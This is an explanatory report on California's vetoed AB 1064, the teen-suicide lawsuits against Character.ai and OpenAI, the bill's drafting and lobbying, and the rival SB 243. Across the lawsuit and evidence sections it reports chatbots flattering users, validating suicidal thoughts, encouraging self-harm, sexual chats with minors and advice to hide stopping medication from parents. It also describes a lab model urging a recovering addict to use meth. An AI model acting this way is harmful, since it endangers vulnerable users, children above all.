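# California's AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, and Governor Newsom's 2025 veto

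## Teenagers, companion chatbots and the lawsuits behind the bill

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was a 2025 California bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of a list of harms, including encouraging self-harm and having sexually explicit exchanges with a child. The Legislature passed it in September. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October and signed a narrower bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243.

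Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, carried the bill as its author. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents and lobbies on children's use of technology, was its sponsor, which in California means an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. Much of the evidence legislators read about teenagers and chatbots came from this organisation, which was asking them to pass the bill.

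### How companion chatbots work on their users

A companion chatbot can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies sell these chatbots through services such as Character.ai, Replika and Nomi, where a user picks or builds a character, gives it a name and personality, and returns to it as a friend, partner or therapist. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July staff analysis, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), describes millions of user-made characters on Character.ai alone, including some that imitate celebrities, parents or girlfriends.

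Much of a companion chatbot's appeal comes from its memory. The software stores what a user has typed about school, a quarrel at home or a break-up and works it into later conversations, so that each exchange seems to continue a relationship. It also generates unprompted personal questions, such as how last night's argument ended. Some products send texts or emails to draw users back, according to Common Sense Media's fact sheet on the bill, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*. AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot rested largely on features of this kind. Replies also tend to affirm whatever the user has just written.

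Users value companion chatbots for comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement, according to research by Fraser and colleagues quoted in *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis that Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a successor bill. Most of those users knew, on reflection, that they weren't talking to a person, but the attachment still felt meaningful to them. Fraser and colleagues also warn that a relationship requiring nothing in return may displace human relationships, particularly for young users who are still learning how to have them.

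The constant affirmation comes from how chatbots are trained. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then train it further using people's ratings of its answers, which makes the kinds of answer people rated highly more likely. People tend to give good ratings to agreement and praise, even when contradiction would serve them better, so this training encourages both. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or safety.

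*Governor's Veto* (2025), a legislative staff analysis of AB 1064 written after the governor rejected it, cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues that took this to an extreme. The researchers trained models to win approval from simulated users. One model urged "Pedro", a taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, to take a small dose to get through the week. Because Pedro was fictional and the model was a laboratory product, the example shows that training for approval can produce such advice, but not how often commercial chatbots give it.

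General-purpose chatbots go through the same kind of training. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini write in the first person, use the language of emotion and can draw on earlier chats, so the Assembly committee's analysis treats them as possible companions too. OpenAI has known about users' attachment to its models since at least August 2024. Its safety report on GPT-4o, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes at length, described early testers writing to the model as if they had formed a bond with it ("This is our last day together"). OpenAI judged these instances benign but wanted them studied over longer periods. In the spring of 2025 it withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o after four days because the update made the model flatter users too much. One user had reported giving up medication for a spiritual awakening, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them.

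### Three families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first of the cases that legislators cited. Her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. That October she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, in federal court, along with Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google was a defendant partly because it had rehired both founders weeks before the suit, in a deal that brought Character.ai $2.7 billion (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

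Garcia alleged that Sewell had withdrawn from his ordinary life over months of highly sexualised conversation with a chatbot character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. In the excerpts reprinted in the legislative analyses, the chatbot at one stage objected to those thoughts, though in the voice of a lover who could not bear to lose him. On his last night, however, Sewell wrote that he could "come home" to the character, and it urged him to do so. That final exchange does not mention suicide, which suggests that a filter for dangerous words would have caught little.

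Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects a chatbot's output. The judge rejected the argument and let most of the family's claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims would be legally valid if the family's account were true. The parties settled without a trial, so no court decided whether that account was true.

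The Texas suit, from December 2024, also targeted Character.ai, but the teenager in this case survived. J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, had liked going to church and taking walks with his mother. His family alleges that within six months of starting to use several Character.ai companions, he had begun to injure himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrawn from his family. His mother searched his phone while he slept and found screenshots in which one chatbot brought up self-harm as a way to cope with sadness. Another responded to his complaint about limits on screen time by suggesting that his parents "didn't deserve to have kids", and a third suggested that killing them might be an acceptable response. The screenshots make it much easier to prove what the chatbots said than to show how far their words, rather than something else in his life, caused his decline.

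Character.ai and Google agreed to settle suits from families in several states, including Texas. Outside court, Character.ai responded mainly by changing its product. In October 2025 it announced a ban on users under 18, age verification and crisis resources. By then it faced more claims, including one from the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, three months before Sewell.

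A year later the company was in bankruptcy, and its statement of 12 October 2026, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, so anyone with an open claim now has to pursue it alongside the other creditors. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million and plans to keep it running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. The bankruptcy court has scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

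The third case concerned ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, rather than a companion app. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, while AB 1064 was before the state Senate. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. The Raines allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, cut him off from the people close to him, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him extensive information about methods. The bill's supporters say the Raines also allege that it helped draft a note to his parents. Bloomberg Government called the suit the first of its kind against OpenAI. California's 2026 law on children and chatbots is named after Adam.

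In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed his misuse of the product and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts are partly compatible, because over months of conversation a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still, at other moments, produce the replies that the family describes. A jury would have to decide which influenced Adam more.

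No jury has heard *Raine*. On 3 February 2026 a judge joined it with eleven other suits against OpenAI from around California so that one court could manage them. OpenAI supported the move, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve cases until a single trial judge took over, so the family that had sued first had to wait. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. It was still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

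State governments have meanwhile adopted the families' theory. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to keep people using the product and make them dependent on it. No court has tested these allegations either.

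### What the surveys and tests measured

The lawsuits describe individual children, and for evidence about teenagers more broadly, legislators relied heavily on Common Sense Media. In April and May 2025 NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the organisation. Nearly three quarters had tried an AI companion, and just over half used one regularly, defined as at least a few times a month. About a third used companions for social purposes or relationships.

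According to the sponsor's fact sheet, roughly a third of users also reported "negative experiences". That label covers both discomfort with something the chatbot had said or done and choosing to confide a serious matter to AI instead of to a person. The second may well worry a parent, but the teenager may not have minded it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, drawing on a report by Minnesota's attorney general, gives lower figures: about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. The gap is probably due largely to differences in what each survey counted as a companion, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. By either set of figures, use is common among American teenagers, so a harm that affected only a tiny share of them would still reach many children.

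Common Sense Media also tested products, working with researchers at Stanford. Testers posing as teenagers held conversations with Character.ai, Replika and Nomi, and the organisation assessed Meta's AI assistant separately. It concluded that the chatbots "easily produce harmful sexual content, stereotypes, and dangerous 'advice'". The tests are good evidence that such replies can occur, but testers looking for bad output are not typical users, and the results don't show how often an ordinary 14-year-old would meet one. The legal test in AB 1064 was what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of, so a demonstration counts for a great deal even without that rate.

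In December 2025, after the veto, 42 state attorneys general sent 13 AI companies a letter that included a sample of reports they had received from parents. In one, a chatbot claimed to be a real person who felt abandoned when the child left. In another, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication for mental illness and explained how to hide this from the parents. The attorneys general selected these accounts to make a case, and the letter doesn't show how common they are.

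The strongest study since the veto is an experiment that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They found that AI validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than humans did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they had been right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that trains for engagement has little commercial reason to remove the sycophancy. Unlike the survey, this work shows cause and effect, but it tested personal conflicts, which are very different from suicidal crises.

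The evidence is weaker for the kinds of harm alleged in the lawsuits. OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 of its users may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has treated 15 patients with delusions linked to chatbot use. Neither figure separates people whom a chatbot made ill from people who were already ill when they used one. Psychiatrists who see a link have not called it causal. It is also hard to establish cause in the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, because the chat logs record the messages each boy exchanged with a chatbot but cannot show what would have happened if the replies had been different.

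Researchers would need records that only the companies hold to learn how often chatbots harm children. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought some of that information in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The agency issued the orders to begin a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. California's Legislature passed AB 1064 the same month, without waiting for the companies' answers.

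## What the bill required, and whether it amounted to a ban

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 in February 2025 to regulate almost every AI product that children use. By the time the Legislature passed it in September, the bill covered only companion chatbots. Opponents continued to argue that even this narrower bill would shut minors out of ordinary tools such as ChatGPT. Whether they were right depends on a few phrases in the final text.

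### How the text shrank

The early bill was modeled on the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and puts heavier duties on riskier ones. The Assembly privacy committee compared the two in its April analysis. The bill would have created a nine-member LEAD for Kids Standards Board to write rules classifying products as prohibited, high risk, moderate risk or low risk.

The archived text in AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025* (2025) put companion chatbots in the prohibited tier if they could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, manipulate the child into harmful behaviour or cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". That tier also included systems that assessed children's emotions, collected most kinds of biometric data or gave children social scores, which are ratings of behaviour or character that could count against them in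 unrelated parts of life. Software that graded pupils or aimed advertisements at children was high risk, and its developers would have had to assess it before and after release. Developers would also have had to register and label their products and submit them to independent audits, mostly from July 2028.

The board was expensive, and California was short of money. In May, Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. These amendments removed the board, tiers, labels and audits. According to Common Sense Media's fact sheet, the bill's amendments saved several million dollars in total, leaving a cost in the low hundreds of thousands. The Senate Appropriations Committee later reported that the bill would cost the state Justice Department about $500,000 or less, for one more lawyer, a legal secretary and outside experts.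 The committee could not estimate the cost to the courts.

The May version directly banned "covered products", which included the chatbots and other systems from the old prohibited tier, such as social scoring and emotion detection. Developers could not build such a product for children, and companies could not use one on them. A company with a covered product for adults had to take reasonable steps to keep children away from it. The Assembly passed this version on 2 June by 59 votes to 12. The next day, the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media (2025), announced that the bill "would ban AI companions for minors".

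The bill still restricted training AI on children's personal information. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected that developers gather training data from the internet in bulk and cannot check each item for a child's details. In response, Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to drop the general consent rule for training, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A narrower rule for covered products was still in the bill in August. CCIA (2025) objected that a developer might violate it by training on a conversation in which a parent asked for a birthday poem and gave a ten-year-old's date of birth.

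Amendments on 5 September removed the covered products, the training rule and the whistleblower protections, according to the Senate's floor analysis. They also added a new definition of a companion chatbot and the exclusion for customer-service bots that CCIA had requested in August. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 6 on 10 September, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 60 to 8 on 11 September, the date given in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025). Three Assembly members who had opposed the bill in June (Castillo, Dixon and Sanchez) voted for the September text.

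### What the final text required

The September definition, given in full in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), drew on a New York law about chatbots and suicide. The bill covered only companion chatbots, which it defined as generative AI systems that simulated "a sustained humanlike relationship" by doing all of three things. They retained information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences to personalise the conversation and keep it going, asked unprompted emotional questions that went beyond a direct response to the user, and sustained a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

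The bill also excluded systems that a business used solely for customer service or for its own internal work, and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. It had no exclusion for education.

An operator, meaning the company or public body offering the chatbot, could not make a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 in California unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of:

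- encouraging the child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating;
- offering mental health therapy without a qualified professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult;
- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity, including the creation of child sexual abuse material;
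- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
- putting validation of what the user believes or wants ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- optimising engagement in a way that overrode the guardrails against the other five.

Until 1 January 2027, the ban would have applied only where the operator actually knew a user was a child. From that date, the operator would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had "reasonably determined" otherwise. In practice, this would have required some form of age assurance, meaning any method of establishing whether a user is a minor. The timetable copied SB 976, a 2024 California law on addictive social media feeds. Two days before the final vote on AB 1064, a federal appeals court refused to block SB 976's age rule (Daily Journal, *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*, 2025), so the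 drafters had some reason to think their own version would survive.

The bill would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation and a court order to stop it. It also included a private right of action, under which a child who suffered actual harm because of a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued the operator for compensation, punitive damages and legal fees.

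### One forbidden answer in a million

Most safety law requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harms it can foresee. AB 1064 would have judged a chatbot only by what it could foreseeably do, regardless of whether the company had taken reasonable care.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this requirement was. Suppose a chatbot gives one forbidden answer per million conversations with minors, and minors have ten million conversations with it in a year. The operator should expect about ten forbidden answers that year. The chance of having none is 0.999999 to the power of ten million, or roughly 1 in 22,000.

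Better engineering would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. If the chatbot were a hundred times safer, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one forbidden answer during the year. A thousandfold improvement would lower the chance to about 1%, but to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate per conversation was that low, the operator would need around three billion test conversations without a failure. The operator would also struggle to argue that such failures were unforeseeable, because the bill's opening findings stated that safety measures become less effective over long conversations and when users express distress indirectly.

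Read literally, the bill set a test that no ordinary precaution could meet. Training, filters and human monitoring make a forbidden answer less likely, but the chatbot remains capable of giving one. A chatbot limited to replies that people had written and approved in advance would meet the test, but it probably would not count as generative AI.

Supporters read the test less strictly. Common Sense Media took it to mean that operators had to have guardrails, and the text offered some support for this. One finding was critical of chatbots that "lack adequate safety protections", and the last item on the list referred to "required safety guardrails". A court might have concluded that an operator with good guardrails had done enough, because "foreseeably" covered only what a careful company would expect in normal use. But the drafters used "reasonably" in the rule on age and not in the rule on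 safety, and courts tend to treat such differences as deliberate. The literal reading therefore seems likelier, though the veto meant that no court had to decide between them.

The bill also left open what counted as one violation. It prohibited making the chatbot available to a child, so an operator could break the law before the chatbot gave any forbidden answer. Suppose the ten million conversations in the invented case came from 500,000 minors. A court that counted the whole product as one violation would set the penalty at $25,000. Counting each of the ten forbidden answers would make it $250,000, and counting each child would make it $12.5 billion. The phrase "available to a child" best fits counting by child. A court might have reduced a sum that large as an excessive fine, but a company's lawyers could not have relied on that. Companies could more easily have estimated a maximum for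 families' claims, because each family would have had to prove actual harm.

### The coalition's argument that it was a ban

The coalition, which included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, argued that these provisions together would drive minors off general-purpose chatbots, which companies build for many tasks and do not sell mainly as companions. Assembly members had this argument in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) when they cast their final vote. The coalition had been making much the same prediction since June, when CCIA (2025) warned legislators that companies could comply only by "effectively denying all AI service to children". The bill had changed a great deal since June.

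In its veto request of 19 September, CCIA (2025) challenged the bill's definition, arguing that most chatbots retain context and will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. It added that the bill did not define "emotion-based", so a chatbot that asked whether a user needed anything might be asking about a desire, and therefore an emotion. A chatbot that prompted a child to keep a journal of their feelings, as mental health professionals often recommend, would qualify even more easily.

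Supporters did not dispute that the definition covered general-purpose chatbots. The disagreement was over whether this breadth was a mistake. *Governor's Veto* states that the definition "embraces" general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships, and gives as its example the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used. A definition limited to companion apps would not have covered one of the two deaths that the findings cited.

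The coalition was right about ChatGPT but overstated the bill's reach beyond it. In its September letter, it objected to some wording that the amendments had already removed, such as a reference to products "intended to be used" by children. It also cited a technical-support chatbot as an example of overreach, a page after thanking the Legislature for excluding customer service. The coalition claimed that the bill would break the underlying models that adults use, because nobody can separate a model from the chatbot built on it. But the ban applied to offering a companion chatbot to a child, so a company could have kept the same model in its adult product or used it for minors in a product without the companion features.

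The coalition also claimed that no operator could guarantee a general-purpose model's behaviour. It argued that if a teenager asked for weight-loss tips without mentioning an eating disorder, ordinary advice could count as encouraging disordered eating, and the operator would be liable for something it had no means of knowing. That example is weak, since the bill prohibited encouragement and a court would probably not stretch the word to cover sensible dietary advice. The broader claim still holds, because the invented case above does not depend on ambiguity about what the chatbot said.

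Bauer-Kahan answered that companies should release companion chatbots to children only if they were "safe by design", as Lima-Strong reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025). On that view, companies that cannot yet meet the standard should keep their chatbots away from children until they can. This position is coherent, and the evidence from the lawsuits gives it some support, but it accepts the coalition's prediction for any chatbot that stayed within the definition.

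The item on validation and factual accuracy was the worst drafted. The coalition asked whether a chatbot would have to coldly give the facts if a seven-year-old asked ChatGPT whether Santa is real, or if a child asked whether a sick parent will die. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics said the bill would leave companies and regulators to decide what was factual.

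The bill did not require every answer to be accurate. A chatbot that got a date wrong would not be validating anyone's beliefs. A chatbot could also answer the child with the sick parent gently and truthfully by saying that it did not know and suggesting an adult to talk to. But a chatbot that tells a seven-year-old that Santa is real puts the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy, and the text made no exception for kindness or make-believe. Legislative staff summarised this item as "excessive sycophancy", but the item did not contain the word "excessive". Because the test was what a chatbot was capable of doing, an operator also could not offer a 17-year-old a chatbot that would reassure a small child about Santa. Limiting the item to validation that endangered the child would have removed the problem.

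The coalition therefore concluded that companies would exclude minors, who would lose customised tutors, translation tools and help with foreign languages. On 9 September, CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) described a prohibition on "any chatbot" that children might reach, but an updated release six days later changed this to "many chatbots". The coalition also warned that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax receipts. The estimate was based on the state missing out on the main economic gains from AI, which a law about minors and companion chatbots could hardly have caused.

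Operators still had an incentive to exclude minors. Character.ai chose to do so in October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and without AB 1064 in force. The coalition also argued, less convincingly, that children who lied about their age would expose an operator to liability. The bill protected any operator that had reasonably determined that a user was an adult, though from 2027 this would have required adults to go through age assurance as well.

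Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted erotica and addictive engagement and "would have still allowed for educational tools". Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) also described a limit on chatbots "without guardrails in place". This was softer than the group's June announcement, which had described a ban.

The coalition also called the bill unconstitutional, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Assembly privacy committee had argued in April that the earlier version's restrictions did not depend on the content of speech. That argument would have been difficult to make for the September list, which singled out what a chatbot might encourage or validate. Courts have long let states keep sexual material from minors, so the item on explicit interactions was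 easier to defend than the one on factual accuracy. A severability clause would have allowed a court to strike down one item and keep the other.

### Switching off a feature

The bill applied only to chatbots with all three companion features, so an operator could also have kept its teenage users by turning off one of those features for minors.

A lack of memory would have been the easiest for an operator to prove. CCIA conceded in its letter that a chatbot might avoid the definition if its operator had "explicitly configured [it] to retain no context". The operator could have deleted a minor's earlier sessions and shown a court the setting. Some doubt would have remained about a single long conversation, because the bill referred to "prior interactions or user sessions" and a message from an hour earlier might count as a prior interaction. A tutoring chatbot without memory would also have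 been unable to recall which fractions a pupil had struggled with the week before.

Removing unprompted emotional questions would have done little harm to a homework helper. An operator could not have guaranteed that the model would never ask one, but an occasional stray question would probably not have made the homework helper count as a companion, because the definition covered what a chatbot did, while the safety test covered what it was capable of doing. The vagueness of "emotion-based" was a bigger risk, because a cautious operator might have stopped its chatbot from asking a troubled teenager how they were coping, which is sometimes the right question. Refusing all sustained conversation about personal matters would have been worse, because the chatbot would have turned away children who brought up a problem themselves.

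AB 1064 therefore came close to banning companion chatbots for minors as companies then built them, but it did not ban minors from using AI. OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT available to a 15-year-old by turning off its memory or stopping it from asking emotional questions. Some companies might still have excluded minors rather than risk penalties of $25,000 per violation over their reading of the definition.

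A company could have avoided all six of the bill's prohibitions by removing either memory of earlier sessions or emotional questions from its chatbot, which would have weakened the bill's protection. A chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions could have encouraged a 14-year-old to harm himself, and AB 1064 would have given his parents no claim. Supporters could reasonably answer that memory and emotional questions create much of a user's attachment to a chatbot, so removing either would make it less dangerous.

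## The rival bill, the lobbying and the veto, September and October 2025

AB 1064 reached Newsom's desk together with a second chatbot bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. SB 243 required operators to take certain precautions with all users and a few more with minors, but it was not meant to keep minors away from companion chatbots. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan voted for each other's bills and wanted Newsom to sign both.

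### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot more broadly than AB 1064 did. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), defines it as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". AB 1064 covered only chatbots that had all three companion features, so an operator could have avoided coverage by turning one off. Doing so would probably not exempt ChatGPT from SB 243, because ChatGPT could still meet a user's social needs.

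Under SB 243, a chatbot's capabilities determine whether the law covers it, and operators of covered chatbots must take precautions, whereas AB 1064 would have used capabilities to determine whether a covered chatbot was safe enough for a child.

The law exempts bots used only for customer service, technical assistance or a company's own operations. It also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart-speaker voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. TechNet still thought the definition too vague. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), it asked whether a chatbot that conducted a mock interview would meet a user's social needs.

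Operators owe some duties to users of every age. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must state clearly that it is not. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. They may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol online.

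SB 243 does not set a standard for how well the protocol must work. A referral alone might have changed little for Adam Raine, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' allegations mostly concern other things the chatbot told him, and the law leaves much of the handling of such responses to the operator. Megan Garcia, who testified for the bill at several hearings, said after the signing that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The law requires a policy aimed at that result but does not guarantee it.

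When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, even if nobody would be fooled. By default, it must also remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. These limits don't cover written erotic role-play as long as the chatbot never directly tells the minor to engage in such conduct. Garcia's lawsuit was largely about sexualised text, which AB 1064 would have covered.

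From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have. The office will publish the data. The law limits the reports to these items, so they won't include how many of the users were children or how often a chatbot gave a dangerous reply.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet objected that an operator could be sued over a glitch in a three-hour reminder. That risk looks small, because the person suing would have to show that the missing reminder had injured them. SB 243 also leaves operators' duties under other laws intact, so complying with it is not a defence to suits like those of the Raine and Garcia families.

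The table compares the enacted law with the final text of AB 1064 archived by AGORA.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 (in force since 1 January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Users protected | Californians under 18 | All users, with extra duties towards minors |
| Chatbots covered | Those that do all three: remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions, sustain a personal dialogue | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs |
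| What the operator must do | Keep the chatbot from minors unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of the listed harms | Disclose that it is AI where users could be misled; maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol; report yearly from July 2027. For minors: always disclose, send break reminders, limit sexual content |
| When a user counts as a minor | Before 2027, if the operator actually knows; from 2027, unless the operator has reasonably determined otherwise | If the operator knows |
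| Who can sue, and for what | Attorney General: $25,000 per violation, court orders, fees. Harmed child or parent: actual and punitive damages, court orders, fees | Any injured person: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; court orders; fees |

Axios reported that some child safety groups thought the knowledge requirement was SB 243's main weakness, because a company can easily say it did not know a user's age. Newsom signed a partial remedy, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 1043, on the same day as SB 243. It requires operating systems and app stores to supply signals of users' ages, which should make it harder for companies to claim they did not know.

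### How SB 243 lost its supporters

Amendments on 4 September 2025, a week before SB 243 passed, weakened the bill considerably. They limited the general AI disclosure to cases where users might be misled, and the three-hour reminders to users the operator knew to be minors. They also replaced independent audits with self-reporting and added the exemptions for smart speakers and video games. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) described the bill's requirements as significantly narrower after the Assembly's changes.

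Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for the bill days before the final votes, in letters that Lima-Strong obtained. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, also withdrew its support. The paediatricians feared that parents would believe the law protected their children when it did not, and wrote that the bill risked "becoming an empty gesture" without audits and other protections it had lost.

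The Tech Oversight Project also objected to the exemptions, the knowledge requirement and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports. Its complaint about video games was overstated, since a game character that can discuss sex or self-harm does not qualify for the exemption. The loss of the audits mattered more, because an operator now describes its own protocol to the state and no outsider has to check whether the chatbot follows it.

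Two people told Lima-Strong anonymously that Newsom's office had a part in the amendments. Padilla said on the record that he had been working "very collaboratively" with the office, though neither he nor the anonymous sources attributed any particular cut to it. He defended the compromise by arguing that a bill protects nobody until a legislature passes it and a governor signs it. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 33 to 3.

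By then only three organisations were on the register as supporters, including the California State Association of Psychiatrists. In its letter, the association praised a requirement to track suicidal thoughts among minors, but the final text does not contain that requirement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill on free-speech grounds. It was particularly worried about a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but the final text does not contain that ban either.

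### The campaigns and their cost

Most of the children's groups focused on AB 1064. By 22 September, nearly 70 organisations were asking Newsom to sign it, more than twice as many as two weeks earlier, according to Common Sense Media. They included the California Catholic Conference and the state's paediatricians. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office would have enforced the bill, also supported it. In August the governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had joined Bauer-Kahan on a panel co-hosted by Common Sense Media and called regulation of the field "essential".

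The technology groups all opposed AB 1064 but disagreed about SB 243. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, continued to object to both. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also continued to object to both. It asked Newsom to veto them, arguing that SB 243 would expose small companies to speculative lawsuits.

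CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, came to support SB 243. CCIA had earlier testified that the bill "casts too wide a net", but by 9 September it was praising the bill as a set of standards that avoided "an overbroad ban on AI products". The Senate still listed CCIA as an opponent the next day. CCIA also credited the bill with banning addictive reward structures, a provision missing from the enacted law. Adam Kovacevich, the Chamber of Progress's chief executive, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable" in an op-ed that circulated in the Capitol before the votes. He wrote that readers would struggle to find an AI tool outside AB 1064's definition.

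Opponents also made the same argument to the public through advertisements. Lima-Strong found in Meta's public advertising library that TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen Facebook and Instagram advertisements against AB 1064. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 advertisements about California politics, over two dozen of which targeted the bill. If its advertisements cost about the same each, it spent around $15,000 on those. That would bring the documented advertising against AB 1064 to perhaps $25,000, excluding any advertisements that ran elsewhere.

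Lobbying cost far more, but the published totals cover every bill a group worked on. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000, and Tech Oversight California, the state arm of the Tech Oversight Project, reported $1,500. These totals exclude any lobbying around the September votes and Newsom's decision. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that she had never before had an opponent "hire new lobbyists to come on at the last minute" to fight her.

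Newsday (2025) reported a larger figure, at least $2.5 million, in its coverage of the veto. Tech Oversight California, which had campaigned for AB 1064, gave this as an estimate of what technology companies and their coalitions spent in six months lobbying against a group of AI bills. Common Sense Media called the effort against its own bill a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), but gave no breakdown. No published figure shows that companies spent millions on AB 1064 alone.

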